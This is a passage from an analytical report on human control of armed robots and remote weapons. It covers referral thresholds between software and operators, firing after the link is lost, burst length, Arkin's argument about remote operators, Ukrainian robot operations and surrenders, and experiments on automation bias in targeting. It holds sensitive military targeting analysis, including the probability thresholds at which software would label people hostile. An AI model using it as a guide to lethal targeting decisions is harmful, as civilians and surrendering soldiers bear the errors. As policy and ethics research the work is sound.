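| 15 | 75% | 20% |
| Software, at any load | 81% | 18% |

With nine objects, the person is clearly better than the software. With 15, the person is slightly worse on both counts.

To decide which objects to refer to a person, the software estimates the probability p that each one is hostile, then compares the expected penalty for its own decision with that for a person's decision at the current workload. Kaza and colleagues set the penalty at 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss, so the expected penalty is 8(1 − p) for labelling an object hostile and 12p for labelling it harmless. At p = 0.4 both equal 4.8, while a person who follows the tree perfectly would have an expected penalty of about 0.8, so referring the object lowers the expected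 penalty by about 4. At p = 0.95 the software's expected penalty is only 0.4 and the person's is about 1.5, so the software should make the decision itself.

In the second experiment, 15 new participants worked on each of 12 batches of 30 objects twice, once under each of two methods. One method sent them seven objects chosen at random from the batch. The other sent them the objects with the largest expected saving, rarely more than nine. The second method produced lower total costs. Across the 14 participants whose results counted, the average difference was more than 25 times its standard error (t = 25.61), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

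Random referral is easy to beat, however, and the participants were members of the public in no danger. Kaza and colleagues also excluded anyone who completed less than 55 per cent of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. The rates therefore probably understate the effect of overload on an ordinary group.

The same method would not be safe for firing a gun without changes. The software made the final decision on more than 20 of the 30 objects in a typical batch, and with these penalties for errors it labels an object hostile once the probability passes 40 per cent, far short of reasonable certainty. If a hostile label led to a shot, this would be level 5. An army that wanted to keep consent could let the software dismiss cues but never approve them. It would also have to penalise false alarms more heavily. If a false alarm counted nine times as much as a miss,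 the threshold for a hostile label would rise to 90 per cent.

### When the radio link fails

People make all the firing decisions on Ukraine's armed ground robots, according to DroneXL (2026), which summarises a BBC report. An officer of the 33rd Brigade explained that a robot might pick out the wrong person or attack a civilian. A person can decide only while the link works, and the argument for letting the machine finish without one has four premises:

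1. Jamming, terrain or delay will sometimes cut off the operator in the middle of a fight.
2. A robot that then holds its fire endangers the soldiers who depend on it.
3. The operator approved the target or the task before losing contact, so the machine would be carrying out a human decision.
4. The software can carry out that decision acceptably without the operator.

The link between an armed robot and its operator can fail. Devdroid, a Ukrainian maker of armed robots, is developing a way for them to return home when they lose contact. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists the ability to operate without a constant link as one of the military attractions of autonomy. The problem is smaller for a fixed sentry gun, which can use a cable.

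The danger from holding fire depends on the robot's job. If it is alone on a raid, the army may lose only the machine. But DroneXL reports that one robot held a defensive position for weeks, and holding fire there could let attackers reach the troops behind it. Engineers have accepted this risk before. Testa's team wanted its remote weapon stations to start nothing new after losing their link. SIPRI reports that Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down incoming missiles, appears to shut down when the uncrewed vehicle carrying it loses contact with its operator, even though its targets are not people.

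An operator's prior approval is a good reason to finish a short burst at a man the operator was watching a second ago. It is a much weaker reason to fire at anyone who crosses a field during the next hour, because the operator has never seen those people and the software would choose them. Devdroid's longer-term plan involves this broader kind of approval. The robot would travel to a chosen place, engage enemy soldiers if they advanced, and return after a set time.

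The usual reply is to limit the place, the time and the type of target so that little can go wrong while nobody is watching. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* notes that older sensor-triggered weapons were mostly defensive, often fixed in place near their operators, and restricted in what they could attack. Devdroid's plan limits place and time, but its targets are people, and an advancing soldier may be coming forward to surrender. A robot restricted to attacking tanks for ten minutes in an empty valley would be easier to justify, though a tank's crew might still climb out to surrender.

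Without a link, people may also learn only later what the weapon has done. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that Ukrainians had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut without a connection or video. Operators later flew other drones there and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. A robot that holds fire by default when it loses its link avoids this problem. It can keep watching or withdraw, and request permission again when the link returns. Some engagements will be lost, but the case for accepting that is strong when the targets are people, because the fourth premise is the least secure.

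A slow link raises a different problem because the operator can still stop the gun, but only after a delay. If the picture takes half a second to arrive, the operator one second to react and the command half a second to return, the gun fires for two more seconds, or 20 rounds at ten rounds a second. Shorter bursts reduce the harm from this delay, but giving the software more freedom to keep firing does not.

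### Knowing when to stop

A gun can be designed to need an operator's consent to start firing but then to continue until someone stops it. If the operator freezes or looks away, the gun keeps firing. With a trigger that the operator has to hold down, letting go ends the burst. The Ukrainian ministry's announcement of its anti-drone turret gives no burst length. Burst length matters little against a drone, which is harmless once destroyed, but a person may fall after the third round and still be alive when later rounds are fired.

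Tracking software may not detect such a change, because the image patch it follows can still match after the man has dropped his rifle or collapsed. The SGR-A1's reported ability to recognise raised arms would not help a man too badly hurt to raise them. If a civilian runs over to help him, she is outside the tracked patch and perhaps outside the camera's narrow view. The operator has to notice all this, but with six cues a minute is already looking at the next one. Watching the result of each shot for five seconds would raise the workload from 72 to 102 seconds of work per minute.

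How much the operator has to notice depends on what one approval covers.

| One approval covers | What the operator has judged | What may change before firing ends |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of a second or two | This person, at this moment | He may fall or raise his hands |
| One person until he is out of the fight | This person, but not when to stop | He may surrender or collapse, or a civilian may join him |
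| An area for a set time | The place and who is likely to be there | Everyone in it |

Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, note that Article 36, a British disarmament group, has called for human control "over individual attacks", while others use the term differently. Control over individual attacks is a demanding standard if each burst is an attack, but much less so if an attack can mean firing grenades across a whole wood. Sharkey's more specific conditions require that the operator be able to notice changes since the attack was planned, including changes in whether the target is legitimate, and have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

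Approving each burst fits those conditions best, but it takes time and may let an armed enemy recover and shoot back. Giving one approval for all the bursts fired at a person is more practical if somebody keeps watching him and can stop the gun. Even then, Velez-Green, who favours a veto for the Korean border, concedes that switching off a gun that has selected the wrong target might save only the people it would have shot at next, not the first ones.

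A second crew member would help here. The SGR-A1 reportedly has an operator and a commander, so one could keep watching the man who has fallen while the other turned to the next cue.

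## The remote operator: does distance from danger improve judgement?

A gunner who thinks the man in the sights is about to shoot has a strong reason to fire first. The operator of a distant robot has less reason to, because the man can hit only the robot. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, listed this difference first among his reasons for thinking that robots could one day fight more humanely than soldiers.

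### Arkin's argument

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, from 2010, gives several reasons. The one about danger has four steps:

1. Soldiers in combat are often frightened or angry, and some then shoot too soon or harm people deliberately.
2. A robot does not need to protect itself, and a commander can lose one without losing a life.
3. The robot can therefore hold its fire while the target's identity is in doubt.
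4. Holding fire in cases of doubt will spare people whom a frightened soldier would have shot.

In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin adds that robots can take on risk for the sake of noncombatants. Armies train soldiers to do this, but some soldiers find it hard in practice.

Much of Arkin's evidence for the first step concerns cruelty rather than haste. In a 2006 U.S. Army survey in Iraq, about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging Iraqi property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report it. None of the findings he lists shows how often fear led someone to shoot the wrong person. He also cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of 400 men fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians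 have disputed that figure, but if it is roughly right, fear may stop soldiers from shooting as often as it makes them shoot too soon.

### From an autonomous robot to a person at a screen

Arkin was writing about robots that, once given a task, choose and attack targets without further human help. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, Arkin and Moshkina treat a remotely controlled robot separately, as an extension of the soldier, and think the ordinary ethics of using weapons applies to it.

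Only some of Arkin's reasons apply to a remote operator. The operator is out of the line of fire and may have better sensors than a soldier's eyes. But Arkin also counted on robots being free of anger and of the tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs. He thinks that tendency helped cause the American warship *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A remote operator is as prone to both as anyone else. In the Iraq survey, soldiers who had lost a teammate committed more violations, and a robot's operator may have friends at the front.

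The debate about Arkin has mostly concerned whether autonomous weapons are wrong, not whether distance improves a remote operator's judgement. Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* traces two rounds of argument between Arkin and his critics. It concludes that the case against autonomous weapons as evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to support a ban. That case has little force against a gun that a person aims and fires from a distance.

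A simple model shows how much the operator's safety might matter. Let p be the chance that the person in the sights is an enemy about to attack, and count the harm of shooting the wrong person as 1. Let L be the expected harm if the person is a real attacker and the operator waits to make sure. The expected harm is 1 − p from firing at once and pL from waiting. The two are equal when p = 1/(1 + L), so someone who weighs only these harms will fire whenever p is higher than that. The figures below are invented.

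| Who is in danger while the shooter waits | L | Fires when at least this sure |
|---|---|---|
| A gunner with a 50% chance of being killed | 0.5 | 67% |
| A robot worth a hundredth of a life, with a 50% chance of destruction | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| The same robot and two comrades, each with a 30% chance of being killed | 0.605 | 62% |

The operator of a lone robot can wait to fire until almost certain that the target is hostile. If two comrades depend on the robot, the operator has slightly more reason to fire early than a gunner protecting only himself. The model describes only these incentives. Under the law, the presumption of civilian status applies no matter who is in danger.

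### Three operations in Ukraine

Ukraine has used armed ground robots in combat more than any other country, and three operations there help test the argument. The table shows who did each job, as far as published accounts reveal.

| | 45-day defence, 2025 | Attack near Dobropillya, 2026 | 28-robot assault, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Aerial drones | Earlier intelligence, then quadcopters | Unknown |
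| Identifying | Somebody confirmed each threat, but it is unclear who | Probably planners, before the attack | Unknown |
| Firing | Remote operator | Remote operators | Perhaps nobody |
| Targeting aid | Role unclear | No reported role | No reported role |
| Aerial drones | Constant surveillance | Watched, corrected fire and attacked | None, according to Russian sources |

Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps says that a single Droid TW 12.7 kept Russian troops out of a position for 45 days without any Ukrainian losses. *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (Euromaidan Press, November 2025) reported this from an interview that the company commander Makar gave to the robot's maker, DevDroid. *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* (Business Insider) puts the mission in December, and *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian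 assault* (Washington Technology, 2026) puts it in the summer. If all three describe the same mission, December cannot be right, because the first report appeared in November. Summer is doubtful because Makar's company was formed only in September, according to Business Insider, so autumn fits best.

The robot's location is also uncertain. Washington Technology describes one key intersection, while Makar told Business Insider that the robot went to several positions at the request of a local command post. It also left every two days for maintenance, which took four hours at first and two later, so it was away for at least 8 per cent of the time initially and at least 4 per cent later.

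Officials told Washington Technology that aerial drones supported the robot by watching continuously and reporting enemy movement, and that its operator, about 10 kilometres away, fired once a threat had been confirmed. The extent of the robot's autonomy in combat is unclear, according to Business Insider. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), states that the AI system "directly engaged enemy forces", but nothing in the unit's own statements supports that.

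The operator could have waited before firing, as Arkin would expect, and also had reason to save ammunition. The Droid carries 300 rounds, enough for about half a minute of continuous fire at ten rounds a second, and a corps spokesperson said there was never enough ammunition. But no account describes a moment when the operator was unsure of a target, so while the operation shows that a safe operator can help hold a position, it does not show that safety improved anyone's judgement.

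In July 2026 Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment published a video of two robots with machine guns attacking two houses. The regiment said that all five Russian soldiers inside had died, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian ground, FPV drones launch assault at Russian position* (2026). FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, supported the robots. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, appears to describe the same attack, and calls the five men an infiltration squad, which had slipped behind Ukrainian lines north of Dobropillya in Donetsk Oblast.

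Artem, who commands the regiment's drone battalion, gives the fullest account in Charter 97's *Украина показала атаку роботов с пулеметами на позиции российских военных* (2026). He said the regiment planned the attack after receiving intelligence about the Russian positions, and that quadcopters watched and corrected the robots' fire. When one Russian ran to a neighbouring building, a heavy drone killed him there. The Russians hardly fired back, and intercepted radio messages showed they had not realised the machine guns were on robots.

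With almost no return fire, the operators were under little pressure. But this was a planned attack on men whom the regiment had already classed as enemies, so the important judgement came before the robots arrived. The accounts don't explain how anyone established that there were no civilians in the houses, or whether the operators offered the soldiers a chance to surrender. The operators were safe enough to make that offer, though their safety did not oblige them to. A soldier who runs for cover has not surrendered, so his running does not make it unlawful to shoot him.

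The largest reported robot assault of the war, involving 28 robots, seems to have failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the story to Russian bloggers and military channels. They claim that 18 of the robots each carried two disposable grenade launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight carried only explosives. Russian reconnaissance reportedly spotted the robots, and drones stopped the attack. By 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed any of this.

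In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) nevertheless treats the attack as real. His article, in 24 Kanal's Ukrainian translation, dates the attack to 30 October or shortly before and places it in Kharkiv Oblast. Defence24 places it in the Lyman sector and cites a Ukrainian site that dates it to 28 October. Axe adds that the Russian video does not show whether any robot got close enough to attack. According to Russian sources cited in Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie*, the robots had no air cover.

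If the reports are right, they support Arkin's second step, since Ukraine lost a large number of machines with no reported deaths on its side. They also show a weakness in the third step. When enemy drones are about to destroy a robot, its operator cannot wait for a clearer view without losing the chance to fire, and might well fire at a doubtful target because the robot is lost anyway.

Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy finds and destroys them. A soldier in the 3rd Assault Brigade estimated that FPV drones eventually destroy 75 to 80 per cent of these robots, according to Dnes.bg's *Украински робот взриви сграда, контролирана от руснаците* (2026).

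### When waiting is costly or teaches little

Robots often fire to protect people. In December 2025 Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade released footage of a Droid TW 12.7 ambushing an armoured carrier taking Russian troops towards Ukrainian positions at night. Army Recognition's *Ukraine’s TW-12.7 Combat Droid Outflanks Russian MT-LB Carrier Signaling Robotic Warfare Shift* (2025) reports that an operator found the carrier with a thermal sight and fired short bursts into its side. Khomenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Machine-Gun Robot Takes on Russian Assault—and Wins*, relays DevDroid's account of a smaller robot that fired at infantry advancing on Ukrainian defenders.

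In both cases, the operators were safe but their comrades were not, as in the last row of the model. Waiting would probably have gained little in the ambush, since an armoured carrier full of soldiers driving at one's own positions is easy to identify. Whether to fire again after the first bursts was harder to judge. The operator did so, aiming into the rear of the damaged carrier, where the troops sat, and some of them may by then have been too badly wounded to fight. The account does not include what the operator could see.

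Units may also want to protect the robots themselves. Euromaidan Press gives the Droid's price as $26,000 to $29,000. Makar told Business Insider that his company raises money from the public and bought extra batteries at its own expense, so losing a robot is a financial setback even though no one dies. There is some evidence that operators shoot back when a robot is in danger. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* description of footage from December 2025, in which a Russian drone nearly destroyed a ground robot and the robot then fired at the Russian line. Firing may not have been a mistake, but it suggests that the operator cared whether the robot survived.

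Waiting also helps only if it brings new information. With the hypothetical camera described earlier, a man 500 metres away is about seven pixels wide. His movements may reveal something, but the object in his hands will not get any clearer however long the operator looks. An expendable robot could drive closer, which a cautious soldier might not do. At the Droid's top speed of about 7 kilometres an hour, it would take nearly three minutes to get within 180 metres, where the operator might be able to identify the object. An aerial drone could get there much sooner. A robot's camera is also close to the ground, as Defence24 points out, so its operator depends on a drone to see the wider situation, and losing that drone removes much of the benefit of waiting.

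Distance may also make operators care less about the people they shoot. Arkin himself feared that flying armed drones over Afghanistan and Iraq from Nevada encouraged "numbed killing", and he cited the view that people who kill from very far away can pretend their victims are not human. Robot operators may differ, because a zoom lens can show them a man more closely than an artillery crew ever sees him. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s first robot-only assault*, a sergeant who took part said that making the occupiers' day worse made him very happy, but an infantryman might say the same, so the remark is not evidence that distance had changed him. None of the Ukrainian accounts compares how remote operators and soldiers on the spot feel about killing.

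### Surrendering to a robot

The best evidence for Arkin's view comes from surrenders. Hubina's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* reported on 9 July 2025 the brigade's claim that Russian soldiers had surrendered to ground robots for the first time. The brigade later said, in The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*, that Ukrainian infantry had already twice failed to storm the position, with loss of life. This time the brigade sent robots loaded with explosives. According to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, an FPV drone and one robot blew up the entrance to a dugout, and then another robot approached.

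Deccan Herald describes a video in which a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" appeared above the trench. The remaining robots held back while two soldiers came out. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* says an aerial drone guided the prisoners to Ukrainian lines. These robots had no guns, so their operators could accept the surrender by not detonating them. Infantry who had lost friends in two earlier attacks and feared a trick might have thrown a grenade into the trench before the soldiers could signal their surrender.

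In a second surrender, in January 2026, three Russians gave themselves up near Lyman to a Droid TW-7.62, a robot armed with a machine gun. Litnarovych reported this in *This Ukrainian AI robot just captured three Russian soldiers*, based on a statement from DevDroid. The footage shows the men leaving a badly damaged building one by one with their hands raised, according to SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026). They then took off their gear and lay down beside the robot. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous, but Litnarovych describes it as remotely operated. Jauns.lv's *Krievu okupanti padodas ukraiņu sauszemes robotam* (2026) adds that FPV drones had attacked the men first, that one of them was wounded, and that the drone and robot operators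 watched them surrender.

The operators therefore had unusually clear signs of surrender. They also had a practical reason to accept it, because Ukraine exchanges prisoners with Russia. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter* describes drone operators keeping surrendering soldiers in view and directing them until troops could take them into custody.

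*Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that an operation using robots dropped behind Russian lines led to the capture of more than 250 soldiers. The operation also used armoured carriers packed with explosives, so the figure should not be read as the number who surrendered to robots.

A machine that had to accept a surrender without a person would need to do several things:

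- recognise raised hands, discarded weapons and written or spoken words, and also notice a man too badly hurt to give any sign
- tell whether a whole group is surrendering or only one of its members
- keep treating the same man as protected while he lies down, gets up and walks past soldiers who are still fighting
- show him that it has understood, and tell him where to go
- stop the other weapons in the operation from attacking him.

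The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms, but this would cover only part of the first task. Arkin listed recognising people who are hors de combat among the profound technical problems still to be solved.

Surrendering soldiers may also behave in confusing ways because their own side might attack them. ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026) describes four Russians who left a dugout, following instructions from a loudspeaker on a Ukrainian drone. A Russian drone then attacked them, and only two survived. If a surrendering man suddenly runs for cover from such an attack, software that watches only his movements might wrongly conclude that he has changed his mind.

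### Firing at a place

Arkin assumes that there is a person to identify. In suppressive fire, the gunner shoots at a place to stop anyone there from moving or shooting back, often without seeing anybody. Makar told Business Insider that the robot's main task in the 45-day defence was to inflict damage and suppress the enemy. Many of its bursts may therefore not have been aimed at an identified person.

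Litnarovych, in *Ukraine’s New Robot Fires Grenades Without Seeing the Target*, describes a grenade-launching robot whose operator can fire at an unseen target by marking a point on a digital map, or a line, rectangle or ellipse to fire across. The makers claim an accuracy of about three metres at two kilometres, but the operator may still not know who is there. According to News Anyway, the maker of a similar turret says its operators sit 20 to 50 kilometres away while they hunt small infiltration groups.

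The law does not require a soldier to see each enemy before firing at a position, but the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target still applies. For an unseen target, the operator has to be sure that enemies are using the place, that civilians are not, and that neither has changed since someone last saw it clearly. Waiting can help only if a drone or another observer keeps watching the place, because otherwise the information just gets older.

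An attack on a building in Kostiantynivka shows how much can depend on that judgement. Ukraine's 100th Mechanised Brigade said that eight Russian soldiers had entered an abandoned apartment building. Dnes.bg reports that the brigade sent in a robot carrying 300 kilograms of explosives and blew it up there. The brigade chose its target well if only the soldiers were inside, but careful steering by the operator would not have protected a resident hiding in the basement. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine clears Russian position near Kupiansk using only robots* (2026) describes another attack on a place, in which some robots carried thermobaric munitions for destroying fortifications.

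Robots could in principle reduce the need for suppressive fire. Infantry often suppress a position so that their comrades can cross open ground, and if only robots are crossing, nobody needs that protection. An army could then fire only at targets that someone has identified. Makar's description suggests that his company instead used its robot to suppress the enemy for longer than soldiers safely could.

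### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all these accounts come from the units that did the fighting, the companies that made the robots, or state media. ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news outlet, was repeating the corps's statement when it reported in *Our terminator* (2025) that the robot in the 45-day defence had suppressed every attempt to break through. DevDroid sells robots, Makar's company needs donations, and, according to Deccan Herald, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy hopes to sell Ukrainian systems abroad. The videos show that many of these events took place, but the units and companies chose which parts to release.

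Failures usually become public when the other side publicises them. The 28-robot assault is known from Russian channels. *ВС России пресекли попытку контратаки роботов ВСУ с пулемётами* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, relays the defence ministry's claim that drone crews stopped an attack by machine-gun robots. Ukrainians do sometimes admit to mechanical trouble. The soldiers behind the first all-robot assault told UNITED24 Media that one robot got stuck and a gun turret bogged down on the way back. According to the Lowy Institute, a Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five.

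None of these accounts reports an operator shooting a civilian, a comrade or someone who was trying to surrender, but that is only weak evidence that it has not happened. The Straits Times reports that Makar's company alone had carried out more than 100 robot attacks by April 2026, and only a handful are public in any detail. Units are also unlikely to release videos of their operators making such mistakes.

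Retelling adds further errors. Deccan Herald reports that Ukraine carried out more than 9,000 missions in March 2026 with robots carrying explosives, guns or other weapons. News Anyway gives 7,500 missions for January and more than 14,000 for May, but describes them as supply runs and evacuations. The March figure closely fits that trend, so it probably counts the same kind of unarmed trips.

Arkin hoped that robots would record what happened around them and report violations. Remote operators already work from video, so an army that kept the recordings could measure how long operators watched before firing and how often they were wrong. Ukraine has published selected clips but no such measurements.

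## Reliance: do operators catch the machine's mistakes?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often the operators of real armed robots notice that their software has mislabelled someone. The evidence comes from experiments, and their results differ widely. In one, people usually abandoned their own answer when a robot giving random answers disagreed with them. In another, cadets aiming a simulated remote gun did about as well with wrong labels on the screen as with correct ones.

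Operators can rely on an aid too much or too little. Relying on it too much is called automation bias, which Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, divide into commission errors and omission errors. A gunner makes a commission error when he shoots a shepherd because the screen labels the man an enemy, and an omission error when he overlooks a rifleman because no box has appeared around the man. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it should have been trusted, for example by shooting a soldier whom the aid has correctly marked as friendly. People often cite the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 as an example of automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the *Vincennes* crew as an example of algorithm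 aversion.

Following a wrong label can be sensible rather than biased if the picture is too poor to show anything and the aid is usually right. Most experiments count how often people follow wrong advice, so their totals include both biased decisions and reasonable ones that turned out wrong.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why people might defer too much to a machine. Following it saves them the effort of thinking, and they can share the blame if things go wrong, which is called "moral buffering". The experiments below measured decisions, not guilt, so they cannot show how much moral buffering matters.

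### Why the catch rate matters

Suppose an aid wrongly labels 50 of every 1,000 civilians as enemies, and an operator working alone would mistake 10 per cent of civilians for enemies. If their mistakes are independent, the operator accepts 5 of the aid's 50 wrong labels and catches the other 45, a catch rate of 90 per cent. An operator who accepts two-thirds of the wrong labels catches only a third of them, and approves about 33 for every 1,000 civilians.

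The software's and the operator's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both rely on the same camera. Both may misidentify a man carrying a long tool at dusk. If the operator would also misidentify 40 per cent of the people whom the software mislabels, the operator would fail to catch the error for 20 civilians in every 1,000, even without automation bias.

The operator may also shoot civilians whom the aid has labelled correctly. The share of civilians shot is ea + (1 − e)b, where e is the share the aid mislabels, a is the share of those wrong labels the operator accepts, and b is the share of correctly labelled civilians the operator shoots anyway. An operator who ignores the aid shoots 10 per cent of civilians. With e at 5 per cent and a at two-thirds, the total is 12.8 per cent if b stays at 10 per cent, but only 6.2 per cent if correct labels cut b to 3 per cent. An operator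 who defers far too readily can therefore shoot fewer civilians than one with no aid. To find out whether an aid helps, an experiment has to test people with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels.

### Camouflaged soldiers on slides

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) described one of the first experiments to compare over-reliance on an aid with under-reliance. They showed 91 college students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army post, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some students had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. These students misjudged 27 per cent of the slides the aid got wrong and 13 per cent of those it got right. The researchers concluded that over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, however reliable the aid was.

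The gap of 14 percentage points is the better measure of the aid's influence, because students who ignored the aid would also have got some slides wrong. Over-reliance can also occur at a higher rate yet cause fewer errors in total. At these rates, a student using a 90 per cent reliable aid for 100 slides would make about 12 errors on the 90 slides where the aid was right and 3 on the 10 where it was wrong. With a 60 per cent reliable aid, the student would make about 8 errors on the 60 slides where it was right and 11 on the 40 where it was wrong.

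### A robot that answered at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Participants decided whether to fire missiles from a simulated drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one picture again without its symbol, said from memory whether it had been marked as an enemy or civilian, and rated their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again and decided whether to fire. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but not that its answers were random.

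| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing reversed after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Accuracy fell this far only in the half of trials where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer. The robot's appearance mattered little. In the laboratory, people deferred about equally to a life-sized machine and a projection of it. Online, a humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain one that answered in a text box.

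People who kept their answer after a disagreement had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who switched. Participants were also more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests they took the simulated killing seriously.

All these people had answered before hearing the advice, so judging first did not protect them. They had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's opinion and could not look at the symbol again. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting, where a gunner can usually keep looking at the person on the screen.

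### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by comparing the wings and tail with a guide, which gave them a basis for checking the advice that followed. This advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and was right or wrong at random. The cadets could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022.

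In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups.

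Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. Skill is another possibility, since people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In practice rounds without time pressure, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, which is barely better than chance. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but each person's score came from only five aircraft, so it is a rough measure of skill. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education made the difference. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the surveys, which may have changed how people treat a machine's advice.

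They also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials with advice. The 516 trials counted must therefore include nearly all of these, whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet. The AI was right in about half, so 229 cases of aversion would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

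The experiment tested only commission errors, because everyone who could revise an answer had first received advice. It therefore does not show whether cadets would miss an enemy the software failed to flag.

### Instant and delayed cues

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested 17 people under much greater time pressure. They watched a virtual landscape in poor light, as seen from a drone, and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A marker around the object turned red if the software classed it as a target and blue if not. The colour appeared at once in half the blocks and after a delay of roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds in the others.

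| | Instant cue | Delayed cue |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the aid | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the cue was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the cue was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant cues caused "blind compliance", while a delay gave people time to form their own view. But the delayed aid was also more reliable, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of reliability. "Blind compliance" is also too strong, because people were still right 50 per cent of the time when the cue was wrong. Had they always followed it, that figure would have been 0 per cent. Nobody did the task without an aid, so the bad light may have caused some of the errors.

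However, the cues had a large influence. With the instant cue, people were 37 percentage points less accurate when it was wrong than when it was right.

### The Australian cadets and the remote gun

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied a task closer to a robot gunner's job. They had 81 Australian trainee officers play gunners who operated a remote weapon from a protected shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues on foot. The researchers told them that civilians in the area also carried weapons, and that they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Ten of the 81 had operated a remote weapon before, and four had combat experience.

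Each cadet watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds each. In half of them, someone in uniform or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or woman walked past a colleague with a gun or a phone. The cadet aimed with a mouse and clicked to fire, which ended the clip. The correct decision was to shoot anyone who produced a rifle or gun and spare anyone with a camera or phone.

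A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial aid that marks objects in video. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on them. The researchers suspected that these cadets could see too well to need labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets.

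| Label on the screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |

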